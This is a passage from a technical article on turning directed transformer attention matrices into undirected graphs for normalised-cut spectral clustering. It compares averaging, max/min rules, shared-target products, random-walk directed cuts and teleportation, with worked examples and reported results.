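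The ordinary Ncut of S usually seems the safer default, because its eigenvalues are well behaved and its volume and cut use the same edge weights. Using I − S makes the most sense when each token should count equally, regardless of how much attention it receives.

### Averaging in current work

Recent work on attention graphs mostly averages the two directions with little discussion. Noël (2025), in *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, computes (A + Aᵀ)/2 for each head and combines the heads of a layer with weights that sum to 1. The Laplacian is then D − W, where W is the combined matrix and D now holds the degrees of W. The paper's only stated reason for averaging is to build an undirected graph. Noël (2026), in *Geometry of Reason*, uses the same formula "to enable spectral analysis".

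Both papers compute a few numbers for each layer:

- The Fiedler value is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, and is higher when the graph is harder to pull apart.
- Dirichlet energy adds up the squared differences between the tokens' internal vectors, weighted by their links. It is low when strongly linked tokens have similar vectors.
- The high-frequency energy ratio breaks the token vectors into patterns given by the Laplacian's eigenvectors, and measures how much lies in the patterns that vary most sharply across links.
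- Spectral entropy measures how evenly the token vectors spread over all these patterns.

These numbers describe a whole graph and do not divide it into groups. In the 2025 paper, a detector based on the last layer's Fiedler value classified 71 of 80 test statements correctly as factual or hallucinated, compared with 60 for a method based on perplexity. *Geometry of Reason* applied similar measures to 454 mathematical proofs in seven language models. It separated valid from invalid proofs with 83% to 86% accuracy when the measure, layer and threshold were chosen using only separate data. Those figures are probably too high, because Noël relabelled 33 to 51 proofs per model as valid after the spectral measure had disagreed with the original label.

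*Geometry of Reason* tests other choices, including the Laplacian. On Llama-3.1-8B with a tuned threshold, the unnormalised version reached 94.1%, and two degree-normalised versions reached 93.4% and 93.0%. The paper does not test the averaging rule, but for its models this omission is less serious than it sounds, at least when the alternative is taking the larger of the two weights. All seven models have a causal mask, so the larger weight between two different tokens is always twice the mean. Self-links cancel in D − W, so the whole Laplacian doubles. The Fiedler value and the energy double with it, while the other two measures stay the same.

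Other papers follow this approach. *Spectral Archaeology* (2026), also by Noël, averages the heads before the directions, which gives the same graph. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026) uses Noël's measures to study how language models process number sequences, and averages "to support standard Laplacian-based graph-spectral analysis". In *Training-Free Spectral Fingerprints of Voice Processing in Transformers* (2025), Noël found that the Fiedler value separated active from passive sentences more consistently than the other measures. That paper's check on direction uses the symmetric part of I − D⁻¹A, which for an attention matrix is again I − S.

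Fewer papers give a reason for averaging beyond convenience. *A Unified Geometric Space for Topological Alignment* (2025), which compares transformers with brain networks, averages the two directions because directional biases depend heavily on the input and the comparison needs a structure that does not. This makes sense for comparing whole models, but it is close to an argument against averaging when partitioning a single text, because the partition should reflect the features of that text.

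*Attention Graphons* (2026) symmetrises the scores before the softmax instead. It notes that models with identical query and key maps have symmetric scores by design, and that models trained with symmetric attention can perform well. But Jamil and Kapadia's test on GPT-2 Large showed that a model trained with symmetric scores differs from one whose scores are symmetrised after training. Scores can also be negative, so they would need to be exponentiated before a normalised cut.

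### Taking the larger or the smaller weight

Two other rules keep one of the weights instead of blending them. The maximum links two tokens strongly if either attends to the other, and the minimum does so only if both attend. They lie equally far above and below the mean:

max(A_ij, A_ji) = S_ij + |A_ij − A_ji| / 2

min(A_ij, A_ji) = S_ij − |A_ij − A_ji| / 2

If the attention weight from a pronoun to a name is 0.6 and the weight from the name to the pronoun is 0.02, the maximum is 0.6, the mean is 0.31 and the minimum is 0.02.

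The maximum is common in work that uses persistent homology, a method that adds links to a graph from strongest to weakest and records when separate pieces join up. *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (2021) links two tokens if the attention in at least one direction passes a threshold, which is the same as thresholding the maximum. *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (2022) subtracts the maximum from 1 to get a distance. *Vulnerability Detection via Topological Analysis of Attention Maps* (2024), which looks for flaws in computer code, takes the maximum because persistent homology needs a symmetric matrix. The mean would have met that requirement equally well. *The Topological BERT* (Perez and Reinauer, 2022) calls the choice a "crucial step" and tests the maximum, minimum, product and mean.

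Underwood and colleagues give some guidance on when to use each rule. They study how to weight a motif, a small pattern of links, when its links differ in strength. The minimum suits flow networks, where the weakest link is a bottleneck. The mean suits a motif treated as one object with a total capacity, and the product suits cases where every combination of links counts separately. They warn that a few heavy links can dominate the product. In a small network of four triangles, the best cut under the mean differs from the best cut under the product, and the two cuts tie under the minimum.

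For attention, "both must attend" is the better rule when a group should contain only mutual relations and a false link does more harm than a missed one. It also weakens links to a token that every other token attends to but that attends to few others. But like the geometric mean, it nearly erases one-way relations. A graph of mutual links may also split into disconnected pieces once weak links are dropped. Underwood and colleagues encounter this problem with stricter motifs and cluster only the largest piece. This leaves some points without a group, which they argue can reduce misclassification.

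Neither rule is linear, so with several heads the result can depend on whether the heads are averaged before or after the rule is applied. Suppose one head has a weight of 0.8 from token i to token j and zero from j to i, while a second head has the reverse. Averaging the heads first gives 0.4 in each direction, so the minimum is 0.4, whereas taking the minimum within each head first gives zero. The user has to decide whether attention counts as mutual when the two directions come from different heads.

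In a single head with a causal mask, attention between two different tokens runs in only one direction, so taking the minimum or the geometric mean of the two directions leaves no links between different tokens. Taking the maximum makes links between tokens twice as strong as averaging does, and the normalised cuts from these two methods differ only in how much each token's attention to itself adds to its volume.

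## Grouping tokens by shared targets or shared sources

Averaging, like the maximum and minimum rules, links two tokens only when at least one attends to the other. Tokens that play the same role in a text may never attend to each other. Suppose tokens 1 and 2 are verbs, tokens 3 and 4 are nouns, and in one head the verbs attend to the nouns and the nouns to the verbs. The rows of A are (0, 0, 0.8, 0.2) for both verbs and (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) for both nouns. The zeros are again tiny weights rounded down.

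In the averaged graph S, every link runs between a verb and a noun. Separating the verbs from the nouns cuts every link and gives an Ncut of 2, the worst possible value. The best split of S pairs each verb with a noun and has an Ncut of 1.02. A method that compares rows would find the word classes, because the two verbs have identical rows and so do the two nouns.

### The two products

Multiplying A by its transpose compares tokens in this way. There are two products, depending on the order:

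(AAᵀ)_ij = Σ_k A_ik A_jk

(AᵀA)_ij = Σ_k A_ki A_kj

The shared-target similarity is large when tokens i and j attend to the same tokens. The shared-source similarity is large when the same tokens attend to both i and j. Both matrices are symmetric and non-negative, so either can define the edge weights of an undirected graph.

In the example, AAᵀ gives the two verbs a link of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, the two nouns a link of 0.5, and every verb–noun pair a link of zero. The Ncut of the split by word class therefore falls from 2 to 0. AᵀA produces the same two groups here, but the two products often give different groups. If two pronouns both attend to an earlier name, they share a target, so AAᵀ links them. If one of them also attends to a verb, the name and the verb share a source, so AᵀA links those two.

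Both products come from the study of citations. Malliaros and Vazirgiannis give the standard names: AAᵀ is bibliographic coupling, which counts the papers that two papers both cite, and AᵀA is co-citation, which counts the papers that cite both. These names assume that rows cite columns, which matches an attention matrix with one row per query. If the matrix has one column per query instead, or the arrows are reversed, AAᵀ becomes co-citation. Some writers use "co-citation" loosely for either product, so checking the formula is safer than trusting the label.

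### A test on word classes

Ferrer i Cancho, Capocci and Caldarelli tested the shared-target idea on language in *Spectral methods cluster words of the same class in a syntactic dependency network* (2005). The points in their network are 5,563 Romanian words, and an arrow runs from one word to another if the first modified the second in at least one sentence of a collection of texts. In "John has apples", both "John" and "apples" point to "has". AAᵀ links the two nouns because they share this target, even though no arrow runs between them.

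Ferrer i Cancho and colleagues sorted all the words by their entries in each of 98 eigenvectors of AAᵀ and measured the lengths of unbroken runs of a single word class. They did not partition the network. They did the same sorting and measurement with the eigenvectors of A, and measured runs in a randomly scrambled order. The table gives the mean and the longest run for each, averaged over the eigenvectors.

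| Word class | Mean run, AAᵀ | Mean run, A | Mean run, scrambled | Longest run, AAᵀ | Longest run, A | Longest run, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs | 2.08 | 2.01 | 1.21 | 25.0 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Nouns | 2.68 | 2.66 | 2.25 | 34.4 | 32 | 13.7 |
| Adjectives | 1.53 | 1.39 | 1.25 | 8.1 | 10 | 5.1 |
| Adverbs | 1.08 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 3 | 2 | 2.2 |

Sorting by AAᵀ clearly groups verbs, nouns and adjectives more than chance would. The paper also concludes that AAᵀ groups word classes better than A, but the gains in mean run length are small, and the longest runs favour AAᵀ for some classes and A for others. The best evidence for the paper's conclusion comes from adjectives, where class membership was still correlated between positions about 881 words apart in the order sorted by AAᵀ, compared with 148 under A. For verbs, the correlation extended further under A.

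Some of the result for verbs may be an artefact. Most verbs in this network modify nothing, so their rows in A are empty. Any eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue gives them all an entry of zero, which puts them in one block with any other words that modify nothing. This applies to both A and AAᵀ, and could explain why both do so well on verbs. Attention rows are never empty, so they would not produce this artefact.

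The study also does not settle whether AAᵀ or averaging is better, because its baseline was the directed matrix A rather than A + Aᵀ. Its network merges every use of a word across many sentences, while an attention matrix describes individual tokens in one text. The study does show that shared targets carry information about grammatical role, which is the main reason to consider the products.

### Discounting popular targets

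A target that every point links to makes every pair of points look similar. Satuluri and Parthasarathy (2011), in *Symmetrizations for clustering directed graphs*, identified this as the main obstacle to using the two products on large networks. In their analysis, replacing the original links with the products connects a hub (a point with very many links) to the vast majority of the network.

Their remedy is degree discounting, which divides each shared target's contribution by a power of the number of links that target receives. Malliaros and Vazirgiannis explain that a shared target is more informative when few other points link to it, because the coincidence is rarer. The same argument applies to the two points being compared, since a point with many outgoing links will share some targets with almost any other point.

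Let D_out and D_in be the diagonal matrices of out-degrees and in-degrees. The two discounted similarities are

shared targets: D_out^(−α) A D_in^(−β) Aᵀ D_out^(−α)

shared sources: D_in^(−β) Aᵀ D_out^(−α) A D_in^(−β)

and the final graph is their sum. The exponents α and β set the strength of the discount. At zero there is none, and the sum is plain AAᵀ + AᵀA. Satuluri and Parthasarathy settled on 0.5 for both, which gave the best results in practice.

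They compared the resulting clusters with external categories and found that similarity based on shared links gave more meaningful clusters than directed versions of cut objectives, the family that includes Meilă and Pentney's weighted cut. This supports the whole approach, but the evidence comes from networks such as web pages and research papers, where people choose each link deliberately and most pairs have none. Attention gives every permitted pair some weight, including pairs with tokens that are irrelevant to the head's function.

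The method also uses only direct neighbours. In *Symmetrization for Embedding Directed Graphs*, Sun and Parthasarathy (2018) describe two points that share no neighbours but can reach the same points, and be reached from the same points, by longer paths. Discounting leaves this pair unlinked. Their solution replaces A with a record of which points can be reached within a fixed number of steps, and a limit of one step gives the original method. This record would be useless for attention because softmax weights are always positive, so a token reaches every token that the mask allows in a single step. A weighted version could use A², whose entries add up the strengths of all two-step paths and whose rows also sum to 1.

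### The forward-then-back walk

The formulas become simpler for attention. D_out is the identity matrix, so α has no effect. D_in is diag(c), the diagonal matrix of column sums. Setting β to 1 in the shared-target formula gives

M = A·diag(c)⁻¹·Aᵀ, or M_ij = Σ_k A_ik A_jk / c_k

Suppose two tokens each give 0.3 of their attention to the same target. If no other token attends to it, its column sum is 0.6 and the target adds 0.09/0.6 = 0.15 to their link. If its column sum is 6, the target adds only 0.015. With β at 0.5, the contributions would be 0.116 and 0.037, so the larger column sum would reduce the contribution much less.

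The reason to prefer β = 1 is that every row of M then sums to 1:

Σ_j M_ij = Σ_k (A_ik / c_k) Σ_j A_jk = Σ_k A_ik = 1

The inner sum over j is the column sum c_k, which cancels the discount. M is therefore row-stochastic as well as symmetric. Every token has degree 1, so the volume of a group is the number of tokens in it, and the normalised cut needs no further degree correction. Without the discount, the degree of token i in AAᵀ is Σ_k A_ik c_k, the attention-weighted average of its targets' column sums, so tokens that attend mostly to popular targets contribute the most volume.

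M also describes a two-step random walk. From token i, the walker moves forward to a target k with probability A_ik. It then moves back to one of the tokens that attend to k, choosing token j with probability A_jk/c_k, which is j's share of the attention k receives. M_ij is the probability of ending at j. Because M is symmetric, the walk is reversible, even if a walk on A itself would circulate, and in the long run it spends equal time on every token. Malliaros and Vazirgiannis describe a similar two-step method by Huang and colleagues, which also uses shared targets and sources.

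The cut ratio of a group U is the chance that a walker who starts at a random member of U ends outside it. There is a useful formula for the cut itself. Let p_k be the fraction of token k's incoming attention that comes from U. Then

cut(U) = Σ_k c_k p_k (1 − p_k)

A target adds nothing to the cut if all the attention it receives comes from one side of the boundary. For a given total amount of attention, it adds the most when half comes from each side. A low cut therefore means that the two groups attend to different targets.

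In the four-token example from the discussion of averaging, the best split of M is again {1, 2} and {3, 4}, with a cut and Ncut of 0.67. Token 1 receives the most attention, with a column sum of 1.6, 69% of which comes from the first group. Token 1 contributes 0.34 to the cut, about half of the total. Discounting weakens each link that a popular target creates, but the target still has a large effect because it creates so many links. This problem becomes severe when there is a sink.

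If A is symmetric, every column sum is 1 and M is A². A² has the same eigenvectors as A, with the eigenvalues squared, so groups with strong internal attention appear in both the shared-target graph and the averaged graph. Squaring also turns large negative eigenvalues into large positive ones. An eigenvalue of A near −1 is a sign of two groups that attend to each other instead of to themselves, like the verbs and nouns. The shared-target graph finds these groups, while averaging splits them up.

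### Using both similarities

Grouping by shared sources needs less correction. Row j of AᵀA sums to c_j, the degree of token j, because each source's attention weights sum to one. A normalised cut of plain AᵀA already divides by these degrees. This cut corresponds to the reverse walk, which goes back from a token to one of its sources and then forward to one of that source's targets.

Satuluri and Parthasarathy add the two similarities because they regard incoming and outgoing links as equally important. With raw attention, the plain sum gives more weight to AAᵀ. The entries of AᵀA add up to n, the number of tokens, while those of AAᵀ add up to Σ_k c_k², which is never smaller than n and grows quickly when a few tokens receive much of the attention. Replacing AAᵀ with M balances the two terms, since the entries of M also add up to n. The graph (M + AᵀA)/2 then has degrees (1 + c_i)/2, the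 same as those of S. Both graphs therefore give every group of tokens the same volume, so any difference between their normalised cuts comes from which pairs of tokens they link.

M is suited to finding tokens that attend to the same information, and AᵀA to finding tokens that are used together. Adding the two similarities combines these criteria, so the sum makes most sense when the tokens in a group should be alike in both respects.

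### Singular vectors and co-clustering

The two similarities can also be computed from a single matrix, R = A·diag(c)^(−1/2), which is A with each column divided by the square root of its sum. The product RRᵀ equals M, and RᵀR is AᵀA after the usual normalisation by degrees.

The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each made of a left vector with one entry per row, a right vector with one entry per column, and a singular value σ that gives its strength. The left singular vectors of R are the eigenvectors of M, and their eigenvalues are the squares σ², which lie between 0 and 1. The largest eigenvalue is 1 and its eigenvector is constant, so the second eigenvector gives the split, as in Shi and Malik's method.

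Dhillon (2001), in *Co-clustering Documents and Words Using Bipartite Spectral Graph Partitioning*, arrived at the same decomposition from a different problem, which was to group words and documents at the same time so that each group of documents has its own vocabulary. The words and documents form a bipartite graph, meaning that links run only between the two sets. Dhillon showed that the second left and right singular vectors of a suitably scaled word–document matrix solve the relaxed version of this partitioning problem.

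For attention, each token appears twice, once as a sender and once as a receiver, and a link of weight A_ij joins sender i to receiver j. Senders have degree 1 and receivers have degree c_j. Let u hold the entries for the senders and v those for the receivers. Shi and Malik's equation (D − W)y = λDy then splits into two:

Av = (1 − λ)u

Aᵀu = (1 − λ)·diag(c)·v

Substituting v = diag(c)^(−1/2)·w turns these into Rw = (1 − λ)u and Rᵀu = (1 − λ)w, so u and w are left and right singular vectors of R with singular value σ = 1 − λ. The relaxed cut of the bipartite graph therefore gives the senders the same entries as the relaxed cut of M. It also gives each receiver j the entry w_j/√c_j.

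In the verb–noun example, one co-cluster contains the verbs as senders and the nouns as receivers, and the other contains the nouns as senders and the verbs as receivers. Each token belongs to one co-cluster by what it attends to and to the other by what attends to it. M keeps only the grouping by what tokens attend to, so it loses the pairing between the two groupings, which may be the most interesting thing about the head.

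### What the products cost

Computing AAᵀ or M directly takes about n³ multiplications, or 64 billion per head for 4,000 tokens, compared with n² for averaging. The result is also dense. Keeping only the largest attention weights saves memory at first, but the result loses that saving because a target that m tokens attend to creates links between m(m − 1)/2 pairs. The decomposition of R avoids most of this computation and memory use. *Bipartite graph partitioning and data clustering* (2001) obtains its partition from a partial decomposition that computes only the leading singular vectors. Standard routines do this by multiplying vectors by R and Rᵀ, so they never form the product of the two matrices.

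A second drawback is that the products give larger link weights when attention is concentrated. Two tokens that put all their attention on one shared target have a link of 1 in AAᵀ, but two that spread it evenly over the same m targets have a link of only 1/m, even though their rows are also identical. Discounting corrects this when no other tokens attend to those targets, because M then gives a link of 1/2 for any m. It does not help if many other tokens use the same targets, because the link weight is then spread across all of them.

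Concentration also affects single tokens. The diagonal entry M_ii is the chance that the walker returns to its starting point, and it is high when token i attends to something that few other tokens do. If token i attends only to a target that no other token uses, M_ii is 1 and token i is disconnected from the rest of the graph, so isolating it has an Ncut close to zero. Setting the diagonal of M to zero restores the normalised cut's usual protection against splitting off single points, but the rows then no longer sum to 1 and the cut has to use the new degrees.

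The most serious loss is that direct attention between two tokens barely affects their link. Shuffling the columns of A leaves both AAᵀ and M unchanged, so neither can distinguish a token that attends to its neighbour from one that attends to something far away, as long as the same tokens still share targets. If a pronoun gives 0.6 of its attention to a name and the name gives 0.5 to itself, this shared target adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to their link. If the name attends only to other tokens, that contribution disappears.

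Adding a self-loop to every token brings direct links back:

(A + I)(A + I)ᵀ = AAᵀ + (A + Aᵀ) + I

The middle term is twice the averaged graph, so the result combines shared targets with direct attention. Adding the identity matrix is also justified because transformer layers carry each token's own vector forward. To keep the row sums at 1, one can replace A with (A + I)/2 and discount by the new matrix's column sums, (1 + c_j)/2.

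But the size of the self-loop affects which cut is best. In the verb–noun example, using (A + I)(A + I)ᵀ raises the Ncut of the split by word class from 0 to 0.96. Isolating token 4 gives a lower Ncut of 0.70, so the best cut no longer recovers the classes. Using A + εI with a small ε weights direct links by ε relative to shared targets, so the user has to choose how much each should count.

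## Treating attention as a random walk

The shared-target matrix M describes a walk in which each move combines a step forward with a step back. The attention matrix A describes a simpler walk, in which row i gives the probabilities of the next step from token i. With most directed graphs, such as web links, we have to divide each point's outgoing weights by their total to get these probabilities, but the softmax already makes each row of A sum to 1.

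When attention is treated as a random walk, a group is a set of tokens that the walker seldom leaves. One advantage of the resulting cut over averaging A is that making the graph undirected doesn't change any of the cut's values. Its main weakness is that it fails under a causal mask.

### Time and flow

The stationary distribution π satisfies

π_j = Σ_i π_i A_ij for every j

Without a mask, every attention weight is positive, so by the Perron–Frobenius theorem the walk has exactly one stationary distribution, and none of its entries are zero. Any starting distribution over the tokens converges to it when repeatedly multiplied by A.

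The flow F_ij = π_i A_ij is the share of the walker's steps that go from i to j, so attention from a token counts for more if the walker visits that token often. Row i of F sums to π_i because row i of A sums to 1, and column j sums to π_j by the equation above. The flow into each token therefore equals the flow out of it, as Chung (2005) points out in *Laplacians and the Cheeger Inequality for Directed Graphs*.

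A random walk on the earlier four tokens, with attention rows (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0), (0.3, 0, 0.3, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.3), has a stationary distribution of about (0.42, 0.23, 0.19, 0.17). Token 2 has the smallest column sum but the second-largest share of the walker's time, because 0.4 of token 1's attention goes to it and the walker is on token 1 more than on any other token.

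### The directed normalised cut

Zhou, Huang and Schölkopf (2005), in *Learning from Labeled and Unlabeled Data on a Directed Graph*, extended the normalised cut to directed graphs by measuring flow. Write F(U → rest) for the total flow out of a group U, and π(U) for the share of time the walker spends in U, which serves as its volume. Then

Ncut(U, rest) = F(U → rest) × (1/π(U) + 1/π(rest))

The first term is the chance that a walker in U leaves it at the next step, and the second is the chance that a walker outside U enters it. The formula can use the flow out of U in both terms because the flow into U is always equal to it.

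To prove it, add up the balance between inflow and outflow over all the tokens in U:

Σ_{i in U} Σ_j F_ij = Σ_{i in U} Σ_j F_ji

Both sides include the flow between members of U. Subtracting it leaves the flow from U to the rest on the left and the flow from the rest to U on the right. These two flows are equal, so in the long run the walker leaves U as often as it enters.

Replacing F with the symmetric matrix (F + Fᵀ)/2 does not change the Ncut of any partition. The new cut is the mean of the flows across it in each direction, which are equal, so the cut stays the same. The degree of token i is the mean of its outflow and inflow, which are both π_i, so the volumes stay the same too.

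In the example, tokens 1 and 2 give 0.3 of attention to the other pair and receive 0.6 from it, which averaging turns into 0.45. In the random walk, the flow between the pairs is 0.106 in each direction, because the walker spends 65% of its time on tokens 1 and 2, which makes up for the smaller amount of attention they send out. The Ncut of this split is 0.16 + 0.30 = 0.46. The next best split, which isolates token 4, has an Ncut of 0.84.

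If the walk is reversible, F is already symmetric. When the scores are symmetric, F equals the kernel K divided by a constant, so the directed cut is the ordinary normalised cut of K. Averaging A with its transpose does not generally recover K. In the three-token kernel used earlier, the link between tokens 1 and 2 is four times as strong as the one between tokens 1 and 3, but only three times as strong in S. The two methods agree when every column of A sums to 1, since π is then uniform and F is A divided by n.

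In slides on their method, Zhou and colleagues say that it analyses asymmetric relationships without converting them to symmetric ones. Li, Zhang and Bao (2012), in *Mutual or Unrequited Love*, instead class it as a symmetrisation, alongside averaging and the two similarity products, and object that all of these treat a one-way link as a fraction of a mutual one. Both descriptions are partly right, because the definition uses directed flow, but the equality just proved means that no cut value can depend on which way the walker circulates. The three-token loop that averaging erased has a uniform π, so the directed cut does not detect it either.

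### Chung's Laplacian

To minimise the cut approximately, we need a symmetric matrix. Chung's directed Laplacian provides one. With Π as the diagonal matrix of π, it is

ℒ = I − ½(Π^(1/2) A Π^(−1/2) + Π^(−1/2) Aᵀ Π^(1/2))

The entry of the bracketed sum for tokens i and j, once halved, is

(π_i A_ij + π_j A_ji) / (2√(π_i π_j))

The numerator adds the two flows, and the denominator contains the degrees π_i and π_j. ℒ is therefore the ordinary normalised Laplacian of the undirected graph (F + Fᵀ)/2. Its eigenvalues are real. The smallest is 0, and the corresponding eigenvector has entries √π_i.

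Zhou and colleagues then relax the problem as Shi and Malik do. They write the directed Ncut as a ratio that depends on a two-valued vector, let the vector take any real values, and obtain the eigenvector of the second-smallest eigenvalue, λ. The signs of the eigenvector's entries divide the tokens into two groups. For k groups, they use k eigenvectors. In the example, λ is 0.45, just below the true Ncut of 0.46, and the signs separate tokens 1 and 2 from tokens 3 and 4.

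Chung also proved a guarantee that links λ to the best cut. For each group, divide the flow across its boundary by the smaller of the two volumes, and let h be the lowest value over all groups. Then

2h ≥ λ ≥ h²/2

A small λ means that some group has a low cut, and a large λ means that no group does. In the example, h is 0.30, so the bounds on λ are 0.045 and 0.60, which shows how loose they can be.

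Adding a uniform self-loop of any size does not change which partition is best, although its size did change the best cut of the shared-target graph. For example, replacing A with (A + I)/2 makes the walker stay put half the time. This leaves π unchanged and halves the flow between different tokens, so every Ncut and every eigenvalue of ℒ also halves.

Zhou and colleagues tested the Laplacian on 4,116 web pages from four universities. They revealed the categories of 2 to 20 pages and predicted whether each remaining page belonged to a student, averaging over 50 random draws. Using π gave clearly lower error than accounting for direction only through in-degrees and out-degrees, which did about as well as ignoring direction. A method based on shared links matched the one based on π, and they showed that it also fits their framework, with a walk that steps back along a link and then forward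 again. The test supports weighting links by flow, but it involved classifying pages with some labels known, which is easier than finding groups without any labels.

### Collapse under a causal mask

Under a causal mask, the walker ends up on the first token and stays there, so the stationary distribution π is (1, 0, …, 0) and no flow passes between different tokens. A group that excludes the first token has zero cut and zero volume, so its cut ratio is 0/0. The Laplacian is also undefined, because Π^(−1/2) requires dividing by √0.

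Chung rules this case out by assuming that the walker can get from any point to any other, as do Zhou and colleagues. Even under this assumption, π can be very uneven. Chung gives the example of a one-way loop in which every point also links back to the start. The walker spends half as much time at each successive point, so the last of 50 points gets about one part in 10¹⁵ of the total. Unmasked attention satisfies the assumption, but a head with this pattern could still give some tokens so little volume that rounding errors dominate their entries in ℒ.

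### Teleportation

The usual remedy comes from PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. At each step the walker jumps to a random token with a small probability r, the jump rate, and otherwise follows A:

P = (1 − r)A + (r/n)**11**ᵀ

Here **11**ᵀ is the all-ones matrix. Every token now has positive π, so the directed normalised cut and Chung's Laplacian are well defined for P. The Python library NetworkX makes this change by default when some points are unreachable from others, with r set to 0.05. Given a masked attention matrix, it therefore returns a Laplacian for a different walk from the one supplied, without raising an error.

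Under a causal mask the jumps do more than fill in zeros. Suppose we split the text at one point into an earlier part E and a later part L. Tokens in E never attend to tokens in L, so the walker can move from E to L only by jumping, and that flow is π(E) × r|L|/n. The flow back must be equal. Multiplying by 1/π(E) + 1/π(L), which is 1/(π(E)π(L)), gives

Ncut(E, L) = r × (|L|/n) / π(L)

The normalised cut is the jump rate times the later part's share of the tokens, divided by π(L), the later part's share of the walker's time. Attention affects the cut only through π(L).

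The choice of r can also change which split has the lowest normalised cut. One example is a masked head with rows (1, 0, 0, 0), (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0), (0, 0.3, 0.7, 0) and (0, 0, 0.8, 0.2), where the zeros below the diagonal are again tiny weights rounded down.

| Jump rate | Time on token 1 | Ncut isolating token 1 | Ncut of {1, 2} and {3, 4} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97% | 0.253 | 0.259 |
| 0.05 | 87% | 0.280 | 0.285 |
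| 0.15 | 68% | 0.350 | 0.351 |
| 0.30 | 51% | 0.460 | 0.455 |

Isolating token 1 is best at the lower jump rates, and splitting the tokens into pairs is best at 0.30. The margins are small, but a user needs a principled reason to prefer one jump rate in order to choose between the splits on principle. Raising the jump rate r gradually replaces one criterion with another, because the ranking of splits approaches the one given by Meilă and Pentney's weighted cut with group size as volume as r approaches 1.

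### Choosing the weights directly

Sevi, Jonckheere and Kalogeratos (2022), in *Generalized Spectral Clustering for Directed and Undirected Graphs*, object that teleportation mixes the graph with one that links every pair of points equally. This can alter the graph's structure drastically, and it makes the walk keep visiting every point even if the original walk would not. They instead keep A and change only the weight of each row, replacing the flow from token i to token j with ν_i A_ij, where ν_i can be any positive number.

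Unless ν is stationary, the weight leaving a group no longer equals the weight entering it, so the cut adds the two. The degree of token i likewise adds its outgoing weight, ν_i, to its incoming weight, Σ_j ν_j A_ji. The normalised version of this cut reduces to the ordinary Ncut of the averaged graph S when all ν_i are equal, and to the directed cut of Zhou and colleagues when ν = π.

Sevi and colleagues choose weights between these extremes. They start the walker at a random point, let it take t steps, and raise its probability of being at each point to a power α. An optional setting adds jumps to this calculation but not to the links being cut. Without jumps and with α = 1, the weights are equal at t = 0 and proportional to the column sums c_i at t = 1, and they approach π as t grows.

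For masked attention, ν stays positive after any finite number of steps, because each token gives some attention to itself. But the best cut then depends on the number of steps, t. In the masked example above, cutting between the pairs gives the lower Ncut at t = 0, at 0.15 compared with 0.39 for isolating token 1. After one step, isolating token 1 gives the lower Ncut, at 0.21 compared with 0.24. After many steps, nearly all the weight is on token 1 and the original collapse returns.

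Sevi and colleagues tested their method on 11 standard datasets. They turned each into a directed graph by linking every data point to its nearest neighbours, and scored the clusters by normalised mutual information, which is 100 for perfect agreement with the true classes. The table gives each method's average score with settings chosen using the true classes, and with settings chosen using an index of how compact and well separated the clusters were.

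| Method | Settings chosen with true classes | Settings chosen without them |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetrised graph, normalised Laplacian | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| Left singular vectors | 59.9 | 58.9 |
| Directed Laplacian with teleportation | 56.4 | 52.0 |
| Chosen weights, no jumps | 65.9 | 62.3 |

The best jump rate for teleportation ranged from 0.01 to 0.90 depending on the dataset, so no single value is safe for all of them. The evidence that teleportation is worse than simple symmetrising is weaker. Teleportation's 11 published scores average 55.3, not 56.4, and one dataset of image segments accounts for its whole deficit. Without that dataset, the two methods score 57.6 and 57.4 when the settings are chosen using the true classes.

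The gains from chosen weights are more convincing because they remain when the settings do not depend on the true classes. The gains in the first column are probably inflated, since searching over two settings, t and α, gives many more chances to fit the true classes than searching over one. These graphs are also quite unlike attention because they are sparse, with the same number of links leaving every point.

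*Nonlinear Laplacian for Digraphs and Its Applications to Network Analysis* does not use the stationary distribution. Its operator remains well defined when some points are unreachable from others, and it satisfies an inequality similar to Chung's. But the operator is not a matrix, so standard eigenvector routines do not apply.

### Metastable tokens

In *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025) apply the random-walk reading to image models, which have no causal mask. They observe that tokens from similar regions of an image attend to one another and form metastable sets, in which the walker tends to stay for a long time before leaving. They do not symmetrise the attention matrix or cut a graph.

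Minimising the directed Ncut amounts to looking for a partition into metastable sets, which the walker rarely leaves. The cut ratio of a group U is the probability that a walker starting in U, in proportion to the stationary distribution π, leaves at the next step. The probability that it leaves within t steps is at most t times that ratio, because each step adds at most the stationary flow out of U. A walker starting this way in a group with a cut ratio of 0.01 therefore stays for ten steps with a probability of at least 90%.

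Erel and colleagues find such sets by starting the walker on one token and taking several steps, multiplying by A each time, so that the result includes indirect attention through other tokens. They can also run the walk backwards, from a token to those that attend to it, by dividing each column of A by its sum and transposing. One forward step followed by one backward step gives the matrix M from the shared-target method, but Erel and colleagues use each direction separately.

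The random walk was tested on 4,276 images from 445 categories, using attention from the image generator FLUX-Schnell. The walk starts from the token for a category's name and assigns a score to every part of the image, and high scores mark the object. The table shows pixel accuracy, the overlap between predicted and true regions (mIoU), and average precision (mAP), which does not depend on a score threshold. Concept Attention was the best earlier method, and DINO is an image model trained without labels.

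| Method | Accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step forward | 73.96 | 54.65 | 82.64 |
| One step backward | 80.55 | 64.02 | 87.20 |
| Two steps forward | 83.73 | 69.58 | 93.68 |
| Two steps backward | 84.12 | 70.20 | 94.29 |
| Three steps backward | 79.25 | 63.32 | 89.80 |
| DINO attention | 81.97 | 69.44 | 86.12 |
| Concept Attention | 83.07 | 71.04 | 90.45 |

A second step helps in both directions, as expected if objects are metastable. The two-step walk beats Concept Attention on accuracy and precision but not on overlap. A third backward step undoes most of the gain, and Erel and colleagues attribute this loss to the walk drifting towards hubs in the background. Because the task supplies the object's name, the results show that attention flow stays within objects, but not that a cut would find those objects without the name.

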